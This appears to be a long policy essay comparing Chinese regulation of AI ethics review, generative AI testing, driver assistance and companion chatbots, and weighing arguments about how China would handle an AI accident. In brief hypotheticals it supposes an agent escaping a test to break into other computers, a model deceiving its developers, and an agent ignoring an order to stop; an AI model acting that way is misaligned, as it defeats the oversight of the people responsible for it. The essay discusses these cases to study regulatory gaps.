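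The third item on the list covers automated decision systems with "a high degree of autonomy" in settings where safety or health is at risk. Software that drives a lorry or sets a patient's drug dose would qualify. Whether a system is covered depends as much on where it is used as on what it is, so the list suits a product built for one job better than a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses.

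Article 26 of the AI measures exempts many of these projects from the expert check. The exemption applies if a project already needs registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI, and officials consider ethics in that process. The ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society must file their algorithms, as 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026) explain in a guide for the law firm Han Kun. The second item on the list uses nearly the same test, so the exemption could cover most public chatbots.

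That would be harmless if filing involved a similar check, but the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected officials to test chatbots mainly for political content. If officials treat such a test as covering ethics, a chatbot could reach the public without anyone outside the company checking whether its users can control it.

The timing also fits poorly, because ethics review should happen before a project begins, whereas a company files a chatbot when it is nearly ready to launch. The measures don't make clear whether a developer can skip expert review at the start because it will file a year later.

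### Would a large model or an agent need review?

The measures set no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so the answers below are interpretations of the text, and officials might disagree with some of them. An *agent* here is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human help.

| Project | Ethics committee | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model for a public chatbot | Very likely, because it could affect public order | Required by the list, but the filing exemption may remove them |
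| Training the same model for internal use only | Very likely | Required if the model can sway public opinion, since no filing replaces them |
| Developing an agent that writes code and sends emails | Depends on the developer's own risk assessment | Probably not, unless officials count hacking as a safety risk |
| Developing an agent to run equipment in a chemical plant | Yes | Yes |
| Installing a finished agent in a factory | Unclear, because the measures mainly cover research and development | Unclear |

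The most important row in the table covers internal use. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt internal use, but the ethics measures cover research. Under the rules as written, a committee could therefore refuse to let a company train a dangerous model at all.

The committee would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. Up to a year can pass between reviews, and developers may train and release a model in less time than that. The project leader must promptly report any change in the risks, but this again relies on the developer to notice the danger and admit it.

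### Who could refuse, and what a violation costs

The committee can refuse a project, and so can the outside experts if the project is on the list. The experts judge whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, but they must also consider the needs of technological development and China's actual situation. For most companies, the province chooses these experts. A province trying to build up its own AI industry, as Liaoning is, may prefer experts who rarely refuse projects.

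No official has to approve a project that isn't on the list. Authorities can act once they learn of a violation, but the measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. The 2022 opinions mention orders to stop the work, recovery of funding, loss of awards and a temporary ban from government-funded research. Such a ban would hurt a university laboratory that depends on state grants much more than a company that trains its models with its own money.

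The three laws added in 2026 give the authorities more grounds for penalties, but they deal mainly with insecure networks and mishandled data. They would be harder to use against a company that protected its data properly but never consulted its ethics committee. Medical research has a clearer penalty, because Order 818 sets its own fines for hospitals that skip ethics review.

Organisations also investigate their own violations first. If the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the authority above it takes over. Private companies usually have no authority above them, so in their case the province's science department has to organise the investigation.

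### A committee on the developer's payroll

The new system makes it harder to use a forged ethics approval, as He Jiankui did. Organisations must register their ethics committees on a national platform, and must register each listed project within 30 days of approving it, so an official who doubts a certificate can check the record. This safeguard works only if someone checks. *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, a Hastings Center essay by Joy Zhang and Ruipeng Lei, makes the same point about the national database for medical research, citing He Jiankui's unreviewed registration.

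An AI company can set up its own ethics committee, so it has little need to forge an approval. It also provides the committee's staff, office and budget. The measures require the company to let the committee work independently and to include people from other organisations, but they set no minimum number of outsiders, so six of the seven members could apparently be employees. Members must withdraw from a case if they have a conflict of interest, but working for the applicant evidently doesn't count as one, because most of these committees couldn't meet if it did.

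There are decent arguments for an internal committee. Employees understand the model better than outsiders and can examine it during training. The company also doesn't have to show its secrets to engineers who may work for a competitor. An outside committee would depend on the company for most of its information anyway. On routine questions, such as whether the training data are biased, an internal committee may well do better.

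A company's own ethics committee is least reliable when rejecting a project would cost the company the most money. Members who block its main product may suffer for it, as members of a hospital's committee may, and they would have to take that risk over a danger that nobody has yet seen. In nuclear power, by contrast, the NNSA's technical reviewers must be independent of the company that wants to build the reactor. The outside experts could partly make up for this weakness in AI, but the filing exemption may keep them from reviewing the most widely used models.

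Employees who disagree with a committee have little protection. Anyone may report a violation to the organisation or the authorities, but the measures, unlike Order 818, don't provide for confidentiality or a reward.

Good committee members may also be hard to find. In 2022 The Hastings Center reported that few Chinese universities taught bioethics, and AI committees need people who understand both ethics and the technology. The service centres are meant to help small companies with this. A centre that depends on fees would also have a reason to please applicants, although its local or ministerial supervisors could correct for that.

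### Signs of use

In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme for AI ethics review. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the programme will begin in provinces and cities with national AI pilot zones, to find practical ways of carrying out the reviews. The 2023 measures had already required committees and expert checks for the same kinds of AI, so the pilot suggests that much of the system was still unfinished more than two years later.

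No AI project is publicly known to have been refused or penalised under either set of measures. Companies may have changed or dropped projects after talking to their committees without outsiders hearing about it. Organisations have to report on their committees' work by 31 March each year, so the science ministry should be able to tell how many AI projects the committees have examined. A published count of the projects they turned down or sent back for changes would be the best evidence that their reviews are more than a formality.

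## AI rules written before harm and after a fatal crash

A Chinese AI company may have to satisfy an ethics committee before it starts a project and government testers before it releases the result. The release checks come from the 2023 measures on generative AI, which the CAC drafted when Chinese chatbots had barely reached the public and had little chance to hurt anyone. By contrast, carmakers were already selling driver-assistance software widely when three students died in a Xiaomi car in March 2025. The industry ministry summoned industry representatives within weeks.

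### Four months after ChatGPT

On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC and two ministries finalised a rule on "deep synthesis", the official term for text, images and sound that software generates or alters. Sheehan notes that the rule technically covered most generative AI, but that its drafters were mainly worried about deepfakes. The CAC published draft measures for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August.

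The CAC could work this fast because it reused parts of earlier rules. Sheehan found that the draft covered almost the same topics as the deep synthesis rule, with more about text and training data. The algorithm registry and the security self-assessment came from the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms. All these tools were designed to control what people read and watch online, so the CAC was much better prepared for a chatbot that wrote forbidden things than for one that could do dangerous things. Zou and Zhang describe the measures as aimed particularly at the safety of information content.

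### What the final text dropped

The final measures were much milder than the draft. A 2023 comparison by the law firm Han Kun shows the main changes.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Covered, if the product was meant for the public | Exempt until the company offers a service to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment and filing | Every generative AI product, before launch | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, with no mention of timing |
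| Accuracy | Content had to be true and accurate | Providers must take steps to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden answers | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't repeat them | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Warnings, orders to correct the fault, and suspension |

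Some of these changes made little difference to safety. No language model can guarantee that everything it writes is true, and a fine of 100,000 yuan would hardly have worried a large technology company. PwC (2023) lists the power to terminate a service among the harsher measures that the drafters removed. Losing that power may have mattered more, although an indefinite suspension could have much the same effect.

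The exemption for development is the most important change. Han Kun's commentary on the final text (2023) says that the exemption greatly reduced the burden on companies building models and reassured those that wanted to use generative AI internally. Han Kun credits public comments on the draft for the change. Read literally, the measures also don't apply to a Chinese chatbot that serves only foreigners, because they cover only services that the mainland public can use.

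The full text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in AGORA, no longer specifies that the security assessment must come before launch and instead refers companies to other state provisions. Officials still tested chatbots before release, according to lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024. Pre-release testing, the firmest part of the system, therefore depends partly on official habit.

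### Two thousand questions

In February 2024, a standards committee under the CAC issued a technical document to show companies what officials would count as safe. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, describes the document as the basis for the later national standard. That standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates it into English. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard they are assessed against.

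The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But it is designed to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its chatbot accepted. A company that follows it goes through roughly these steps.

1. *Clean the training data.* The company samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters everything that remains. When assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand, 96 per cent have to be clean.
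2. *Write the questions.* The company needs at least 2,000 questions that might provoke a bad answer, and has to update them every month. They must cover 31 kinds of risk.
3. *Test the model.* At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company tests the model's raw output, before any filter has removed the worst of it.
4. *Test its refusals.* The model must refuse questions from one bank of at least 500 and answer questions from another of the same size. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the pass marks as at least 95 per cent refused in the first bank and at most 5 per cent in the second.
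5. *File the service.* The company submits its assessment and registers its algorithm, and officials may try the model themselves.

The second bank in step 4 includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

The company must have a procedure for repeating its own safety assessment after an important update. CSET's editors doubt that anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

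### What the questions are about

The 31 risks fall into five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
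| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or automatic control |

None of the 31 is a *dangerous capability*, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. None is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. The standard requires at least 50 questions about occupational discrimination but doesn't require any about nerve agents. An examiner could still include one under terrorism, national security or harm to health, and a careful company probably would.

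Adding weapons to the list would be easy, since the question banks already exist. The 90 per cent pass mark would be harder to adapt. It allows one bad answer in ten, which is a nuisance if the answer is a rude generalisation. But a chatbot that gives correct instructions for a nerve agent one time in ten is nearly as dangerous as one that always does, because the user can ask again. The pass mark also applies to the test as a whole, so if a bank of 2,000 questions had 20 about weapons and the model got them all wrong, its score would fall by only one percentage point.

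Question banks are even less suitable for testing for loss of control. They show what a model writes in reply to one prompt, but an agent might behave well for an hour before doing something nobody asked for. Testers would have to give the agent long tasks in a simulated environment and watch what it does. The standard requires regular checks for *backdoors*, hidden flaws that let an outsider manipulate a model, but a model without backdoors can still pursue the wrong aim.

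Chinese officials know about these dangers. In September 2025, two bodies under the CAC released a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the framework warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and its principles for trustworthy AI begin with human control. It recommends keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data and installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. China's 2025 national emergency plan also puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.

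But the framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and rules faster than the United States would, and there is some precedent. The first version came out in September 2024, and within about a year the authorities had finalised standards for labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after the second version, the standards committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. However, labelling requires few resources and helps the state control information. Testing AI models for weapons knowledge would require specialists and classified expertise, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China's methods for evaluating such risks lag behind American ones.

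As of October 2026, neither the generative AI measures nor their supporting standard specifically requires a company to test for dangerous capabilities or loss of control before release. The ethics measures require a committee to consider whether people can control a system, but do not prescribe a test. Companies that publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers, may face even less scrutiny. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface "etc.", and it is unclear whether offering weights for download counts.

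### Four seconds on the motorway

On the evening of 29 March 2025, three young women were driving from Wuhan to Anhui Province to take a public-sector job exam. Caixin's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi’s EV Ambitions* (2025) identifies them as university students. Their car was a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, and its driver-assistance system was steering and controlling the speed. Roadworks ahead had closed the carriageway, and traffic had to cross to the other side between concrete barriers.

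Shangguan News (2025), a Shanghai outlet, reported the timeline Xiaomi released. The car was travelling at 116 km/h. At 22:44:24 the system warned of an obstacle, and a second later the driver took over. The car hit a concrete post at 97 km/h one to three seconds after that. It later burned, and all three women died.

The driver had two to four seconds between the warning and the impact to understand the warning, see the barrier in the dark, brake and steer. The figures come from Xiaomi, which had an interest in showing that a human was driving at the moment of impact, although the company also gave its data to the police. The police had published no findings when the article appeared on 7 April.

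The same article describes a professional tester using such a system at 90 km/h on an elevated road. He saw a roadworks sign that had lost its lettering and showed only a ring of flashing red lights. He guessed that the car would mistake it for a red traffic light, and he already had his foot on the accelerator when the car did so and braked hard. An ordinary driver who believed the advertisements would have been much less likely to expect this.

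Engineers call this kind of system *level 2*. The car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road all the time, even though she usually has no need to step in. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and a person must take over on request. At level 4, it needs no human help within its permitted area.

### A rule that was a month old

China already had rules on driver assistance before the crash. The industry ministry and the market regulator had issued a notice on it on 25 February 2025, after publishing a draft for comment. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains what the notice required.

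Carmakers already needed a permit before selling a new model. Now they also had to give the ministry technical details and test results for any driver-assistance system. They had to report a crash involving such a system within 48 hours, or within 24 if anyone was injured or killed. Every quarter, they also had to report data on less serious events, such as how often faults had caused the system to switch itself off.

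The notice also covered *over-the-air updates*, which a carmaker sends to its cars over a mobile network. A company can use them to change overnight how thousands of cars drive, possibly for the worse, or to repair a dangerous defect without telling anyone it existed. The notice treated updates differently depending on what they changed.

- If an update doesn't affect the car's main technical parameters, the company files it and proceeds.
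- If it does, the company needs a new permit as well as a filing.
- An update that adds automated driving also needs a permit.
- An update that repairs a defect has to go through the recall rules, and the company must stop making and selling the defective cars.

The notice also covers advertising. Its technical annex bars companies from exaggerating what a system can do or giving it a name that suggests the car can drive itself.

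The notice may have been partly a reaction to earlier crashes. Yicai Global's *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* says that driver assistance had spread quickly since 2024, often accompanied by high-profile accidents. Still, the main rules existed before the three students died. The notice contained no penalties of its own, and carmakers had until June to submit the new details for models already on sale.

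### What the crash changed

On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the industry ministry called in about 60 people, mostly from car companies. According to Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025), the ministry told them to stop overstating what driver assistance could do and to standardise their software updates. *China Bans 'Smart' and 'Autonomous' Driving Terms in Vehicle Ads* (zhangxinyue, 2025) cites a transcript seen by Reuters in which officials banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements.

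Much of this repeated the February notice. The ministry had added a list of forbidden words, and it gave the order in person to an industry under national scrutiny. This looks like campaign-style enforcement of an existing rule. The crash seems to have affected the rule's content less than how seriously everyone took it.

New requirements took longer. By July, regulators were finalising stricter safety rules for driver assistance, according to OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). IT Home's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other departments* (2025) reports that the market regulator and the industry ministry published another draft notice on 13 August, with comments due by 15 September.

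The August draft would require cars to detect when the driver lets go of the wheel or falls asleep, and to respond by sounding a warning, shaking the wheel, slowing down, pulling over or disabling the assistance. Carmakers could not let owners switch this monitoring off. The market regulator would investigate weak monitoring systems and could push companies to recall cars. The draft also ties misleading claims to the laws on advertising and unfair competition, which do carry penalties.

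These proposals would help with drivers who stop paying attention, but would do less for a driver who is awake and gets two seconds' warning. To help her, the car would have to detect a closed carriageway much earlier or drive more slowly near roadworks.

After the crash, regulators also began drafting requirements for door handles, a safety issue unrelated to AI, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025). In October 2025 another SU7 crashed and caught fire, and bystanders could not open the doors to save the driver, whom police suspected of being drunk. Analysts expected this second fire to strengthen the case for the new requirements, which were still unfinished six and a half months after the first crash.

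More automated cars were under much tighter control from the start. In November 2023 four ministries set up a pilot for level 3 and 4 cars (Han Kun, 2023). Manufacturers must first get a car approved, and may then run it only in a limited area with a safety operator in the driver's seat. This is the strongest kind of advance restraint, and the ministries introduced it to help such cars reach the market. But the pilot covered a small number of experimental vehicles, while families were buying level 2 cars in large numbers. The danger to the public depended at least as much on how many people used a system as on how advanced it was.

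### Companions that imitate people

China's newest AI rules concern chatbots that behave like a friend, partner or relative. The CAC accepted comments on a draft from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The CAC and four other bodies, including the police ministry, issued the final measures on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July.

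According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The draft had covered emotional interaction in general, so the word "continuing" narrows the rule and presumably excludes services such as an airline chatbot that apologises for a delay.

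China's rules bar providers of humanized AI services from producing content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under Article 13, as Digital Policy Alert summarises it, providers must also recognise when a user is in danger and take emergency measures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also lists requirements for safety assessments, measures against addiction, and special protection for minors and elderly people.

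What prompted the rules is less clear. Han Kun's note on the draft (2026) cites media reports that "extreme incidents" involving such services had increased the need for regulation, but doesn't say what the incidents were or whether they happened in China. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) refers to rapid growth and users' increasing emotional dependence, but names no particular case.

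Some evidence also suggests foresight. The safety framework of September 2025 warned about emotional dependence on human-like AI three months before the draft. Even earlier, the CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required every provider to protect all users from overreliance, but the final text that July protected only minors. The state dropped the general safeguard while it was easing requirements on developers, then returned to it three years later for the services where the danger was greatest.

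The rules are therefore a mixed case. Reported incidents probably affected the timing, but officials had already identified the risk, and no single Chinese tragedy seems to have influenced these rules as the Xiaomi crash influenced those for cars. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) places the measures in a group of rules and standards that appeared within a few weeks. The others included a draft rule on virtual humans and a system of standards for humanoid robots, which covers physical safety before such robots are common in homes.

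Meanwhile, the government is encouraging the industry it has begun to regulate. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) points out that a 2025 State Council policy calls for faster development of AI applications that provide companionship. Dong and Wang welcome the measures but object that they define vulnerable users by age alone, and want providers to consider a user's mental state as well. Under the current test, a severely depressed man of thirty would not get the special protection that a contented elderly woman gets, although the duty to respond to danger still covers him. Dong and Wang also want a system for testing the risks in advance.

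### An agent that escapes a test

If an AI agent broke into another company's computers while its developer was still testing it, the generative AI measures would not apply, because the agent was not yet offered to the public. Cybersecurity and criminal law would presumably apply, but mainly after the break-in. Even for public services, the measures require reports only of illegal content and of users who break the law. They don't mention models that exceed their instructions.

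Some Chinese experts close to the government want to fill this gap. In June 2026 the newspaper Huanqiu published *携手共防AI“切尔诺贝利时刻”* (李, 2026), by Li Zheng of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. Li discusses a Financial Times warning about a "Chernobyl moment", a disaster that suddenly destroys public trust in AI. He complains that outsiders still depend on companies to disclose what their models can do and how well those models have been tested.

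Li wants the developers of the most capable models to publish standard safety reports. Other organisations would repeat the companies' tests, regulators would make spot checks, and filing would be compulsory for the most important models. Models that could help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure would face stricter requirements. He also thinks regulation should move from reviewing content to authorising capabilities, with permits for using risky models and logs of what they do.

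This is one scholar's opinion, and much of the article criticises American policy. But a researcher at a state institute would be unlikely to ask for compulsory filing based on dangerous capabilities if Chinese companies already had to do it. Li also rejects "crude" brakes on the technology and considers human misuse more urgent than AI systems with a will of their own. If officials share his priorities, tests for weapons knowledge will probably come before tests for loss of control.

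### Which risks wait for a victim

| Risk | Check before public use | What prompted the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content from chatbots | Tests with set questions, then filing | ChatGPT, and the party's older fears about online content |
| Level 3 and 4 cars | Approval, then supervised trials | Plans to bring them to market |
| Level 2 driver assistance | A permit for the car, with test results for the system since February 2025 | Probably earlier accidents; the Xiaomi crash brought stronger enforcement |
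| Emotional dependence on AI companions | A safety assessment | Reported incidents and expert warnings |
| Help with weapons or serious hacking | No specific test | Only non-binding guidance so far |
| Loss of control over an AI system | An ethics committee's judgement, for some projects | Expert warnings |

Forbidden political content gets the most thorough screening, although it injures nobody directly. The risks at the bottom of the table could kill far more people than a faulty car, but the required checks on them are the weakest. The party's fear of losing control over information explains much of this, but cost and convenience probably matter too. An official can decide in a minute whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable. Testing how a car handles unusual roadworks takes many hours of driving, and testing whether a model could really help to build a weapon takes specialists.

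Driver assistance is the most useful comparison for AI agents because it shows what the state can demand once it takes a physical danger seriously. Carmakers have to tell two authorities within a day when someone dies in a car that was using such a system. Their quarterly reports could also reveal a dangerous fault before anyone crashes. The generative AI measures have no comparable reporting requirement for near misses, so a developer whose agent ignored an order to stop could fix the problem without reporting it.

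## Whether these cases predict how China would restrain dangerous AI

China has had no publicly known AI disaster on the scale of the Wenzhou collision, so predictions about how the party-state would restrain a dangerous system have to draw on its handling of other technologies. Researchers who have studied those technologies disagree. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, make the pessimistic case in their *Foreign Affairs* article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). Ding and Li, who credit WANO with much of China's nuclear safety, cite aviation and nuclear power to argue that China can run dangerous technology well.

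### The pessimists' argument

Drexel and Kelley conclude that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". They get there in four steps.

1. *Officials hide accidents.* Reporting bad news can end a career, so local officials suppress it, and the party keeps the rest out of the press. In the 1990s at least a million people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while officials buried the early reports.
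2. *The public can't press for reform.* People who never hear about a disaster don't demand safer rules.
3. *Lessons fade.* If a scandal does get out, the government punishes scapegoats and announces reforms that do little for safety. The examples are poisonous toothpaste in 2007, tainted infant formula in 2008 and the Wenzhou collision.
4. *China therefore takes more risks.* The public, having forgotten past failures, is unusually optimistic about technology. A country trying to overtake a rival also accepts dangers that the leader would avoid. He Jiankui is the main example of this attitude.

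### Whether accidents stay hidden

SARS is good evidence of concealment by the Chinese government. According to Drexel and Kelley, the government covered up the 2002 outbreak for about four months, and the virus infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. China then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, but in the winter of 2019–20 it still took weeks to admit that COVID-19 spread from person to person.

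The Wenzhou train crash is a weaker example of official concealment. The railway ministry controlled the wreckage for the first hours, but Chinese newspapers covered the crash in detail and the official report blamed 54 people. Officials didn't know about He Jiankui's experiment, so they couldn't have hidden it. Their lack of knowledge may be more relevant to AI than concealment, since a developer will usually notice a model's strange behaviour long before any official does.

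Officials can sometimes use the fear of punishment to get people to report mistakes. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy behind his fellowship, Ding says that Chinese aviation staff used to be afraid to do so. According to his early interviews, the authorities responded by increasing the punishment for staying silent, and reporting became very rigorous. This probably works best where there is a separate record of the mistake, such as flight recorder data. AI developers could keep similar logs of what their agents do, but officials would need access to them.

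Good reporting to a regulator doesn't guarantee openness to the public. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. Nobody could have hidden the crash, but investigators had still not published a final report three years later.

### Whether the public can press for reform

Public anger won concessions after Wenzhou on compensation and the investigation team. Drexel and Kelley point out that the press has far less freedom under Xi Jinping than it had then. But popular worries can still reach the leadership. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes how fears of losing work to AI have risen sharply over two years and now appear in policy documents. Party officials have also begun to worry about the public's anxiety.

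Polls show that Chinese people are optimistic about AI, but it is less clear what that optimism means. Drexel and Kelley cite 2022 figures in which nearly four in five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index still shows a wide gap, with more than 85 per cent in China and less than 45 per cent in the United States. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, traces the enthusiasm partly to the 1990s, when more than 24 million workers lost jobs in the state sector. On this account, Chinese people learned to treat such upheavals as inevitable and to respond in the only way they thought was allowed, so their optimism can look much like fear. Whatever the source of their optimism, people who expect AI to be useful may still be furious if it kills someone.

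The harder problem is that people protest about things they can see. Workers know when they have lost their jobs, but people outside a laboratory would learn that a model there had started to deceive its developers only if an insider spoke up. Kelley says in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely get the public's attention. Order 818's protections for whistleblowers now make that too sweeping for medicine, but it is still about right for AI.

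### Whether the lessons fade

This is the weakest part of Drexel and Kelley's argument. No similar high-speed collision has come to light since Wenzhou, and China has kept its 2012 requirement for newer reactor designs. Drexel and Kelley say that new legislation left loopholes for experiments like He Jiankui's. They were right about some gaps, particularly for private companies, but they don't mention that the legislature had made implanting an edited embryo a crime two years before their article appeared. They also attribute the government's turn against He to international outrage, although Chinese scientists condemned him before the government did.

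The food scandals may support them better. A ministry that runs every train can replace a faulty part everywhere, but thousands of farms and dairies are much harder to change. AI resembles both industries, because only a few companies can train the most capable models, but many others can adapt a model once its developer has published it.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would need a comparison with other countries. Drexel and Kelley admit that the United States faces a high risk of costly failures because it leads the field. If new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, the first serious accident may well happen there. They reply that people can steal or copy advanced models, remove the safety features and combine the models in dangerous ways. That is a fair point about misuse, but it applies to any country. Their evidence gives good reason to fear that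 Chinese officials would lose the first days or weeks after an accident to concealment, but less reason to think that the accident would begin in China.

### American trains had to wait too

Drexel and Kelley contrast China with the United States, where they say disasters tend to lead to better safety measures. But the United States is also reacting after a scandal in those cases, and its railways provide a close comparison with Wenzhou.

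On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Automatic equipment called *positive train control* would have braked the train, much as the signalling at Wenzhou should have stopped D301. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal accident investigator, had spent almost forty years urging railways to install automatic protection.

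On 16 October, 34 days after the crash, President Bush signed a law requiring railways to install the equipment by the end of 2015. In May 2015 a passenger train derailed in Philadelphia after taking a curve at about twice the speed limit, killing eight people. The new system was not yet working on that stretch of track. The railways weren't ready for the deadline, so Congress moved it to 2018 and allowed extensions to 2020. They finished installing the system in December 2020, more than twelve years after Chatsworth.

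China acted faster than the United States, lowering train speeds after 18 days and modifying signalling on three lines by the end of the year. However, the response times aren't really comparable, because China had to repair one defective product, whereas American railways had to fit a new system to tens of thousands of miles of track with many different owners. Both governments had a technical remedy within reach and required it, or enforced it properly, only after people had died.

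Safety rules often follow disasters in other industries too. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. A tendency to act after disasters is therefore weak evidence that China would handle AI worse than other countries. Public access to expert warnings is a more important difference. Americans could read investigators' warnings for decades before the Chatsworth train crash and see who was ignoring them, while the Chinese public often learns what experts had advised only after an accident.

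### Why Ding and Li are more hopeful

Ding wanted to explain why China has a very good safety record in aviation and nuclear power without the free press and democratic institutions that researchers usually expect to prevent industrial disasters. He told Schmidt Sciences that American aviation officials had pointed to China as a model when they were trying to improve safety in India.

His and Li's explanation is that companies sometimes have a strong reason to police one another. One airline's crash makes passengers nervous about every airline, so the careful companies can't ignore the careless ones. They form an international association, compare safety data in private and put pressure on the weakest members. For this to work, a catastrophe must be visible enough to frighten the industry, companies must share a reputation across borders, and the association must admit everyone who could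 cause the next disaster.

AI doesn't yet meet the first condition. Ding says that nobody has a concrete picture of what an AI accident would look like, and that in other industries, severe loss of life has usually been the tipping point for new safety bodies such as WANO. His theory with Li is therefore also partly about reacting to accidents. For AI, it depends on an accident bad enough to scare the companies but mild enough to leave them time to reform.

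AI companies only partly share a reputation. After a serious failure in a Chinese model, an American company could advertise its own as the safer choice, and vice versa. Nuclear operators rarely compete for the same customers, so they gain less from a foreign operator's failure. AI companies would probably share a single reputation only after an accident so bad that governments turned against the whole technology.

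Ding and Li tentatively suggest the Frontier Model Forum as an equivalent of WANO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to share safety research and information about threats. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but all six members are American, so the forum could put no peer pressure on a Chinese developer. It also doesn't organise inspections like WANO's. Such inspections would require members to show competitors how their models work, which would give away much more than a nuclear operator does by letting a visitor watch the control room.

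China has started to build separate institutions. Around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, 16 companies announced safety commitments that Singer and Sheehan find substantially similar to those companies from around the world had made in Seoul. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes, followed a few weeks later. These bodies might eventually exchange findings with the American forum.

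Mutual inspection would be much harder to arrange, because an association like WANO depends on experts being able to visit one another. Singer and Sheehan relay reports that some DeepSeek employees have had to hand in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets, and that leading researchers have been told to avoid travelling to the United States.

### Loosening and crackdown

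Chinese rules also change for reasons other than accidents. In *High Wire*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) uses a "dynamic pyramid model" to explain how the government treats big technology companies. The model describes a structure of *hierarchy*, in which a few leaders set the direction and the agencies below follow, and a process of *volatility*, in which rules loosen and tighten repeatedly. The likely result is *fragility*, because such swings can do a lot of damage.

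Roughly, agencies have little reason to restrain an industry while the leadership favours it, so problems build up until they alarm the leaders. The agencies then compete to look tough. When this frightens investors and companies, the leadership eases off and the cycle starts again. In The Strategist's interview with Zhang, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, the interviewer notes her view that regulators have been lax on AI to give Chinese companies an advantage over American and European ones.

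Singer and Sheehan, who link control to technological confidence, also take the economy into account. They divide AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High | Growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes, and a crackdown on technology companies |
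| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI, and a delayed AI law |
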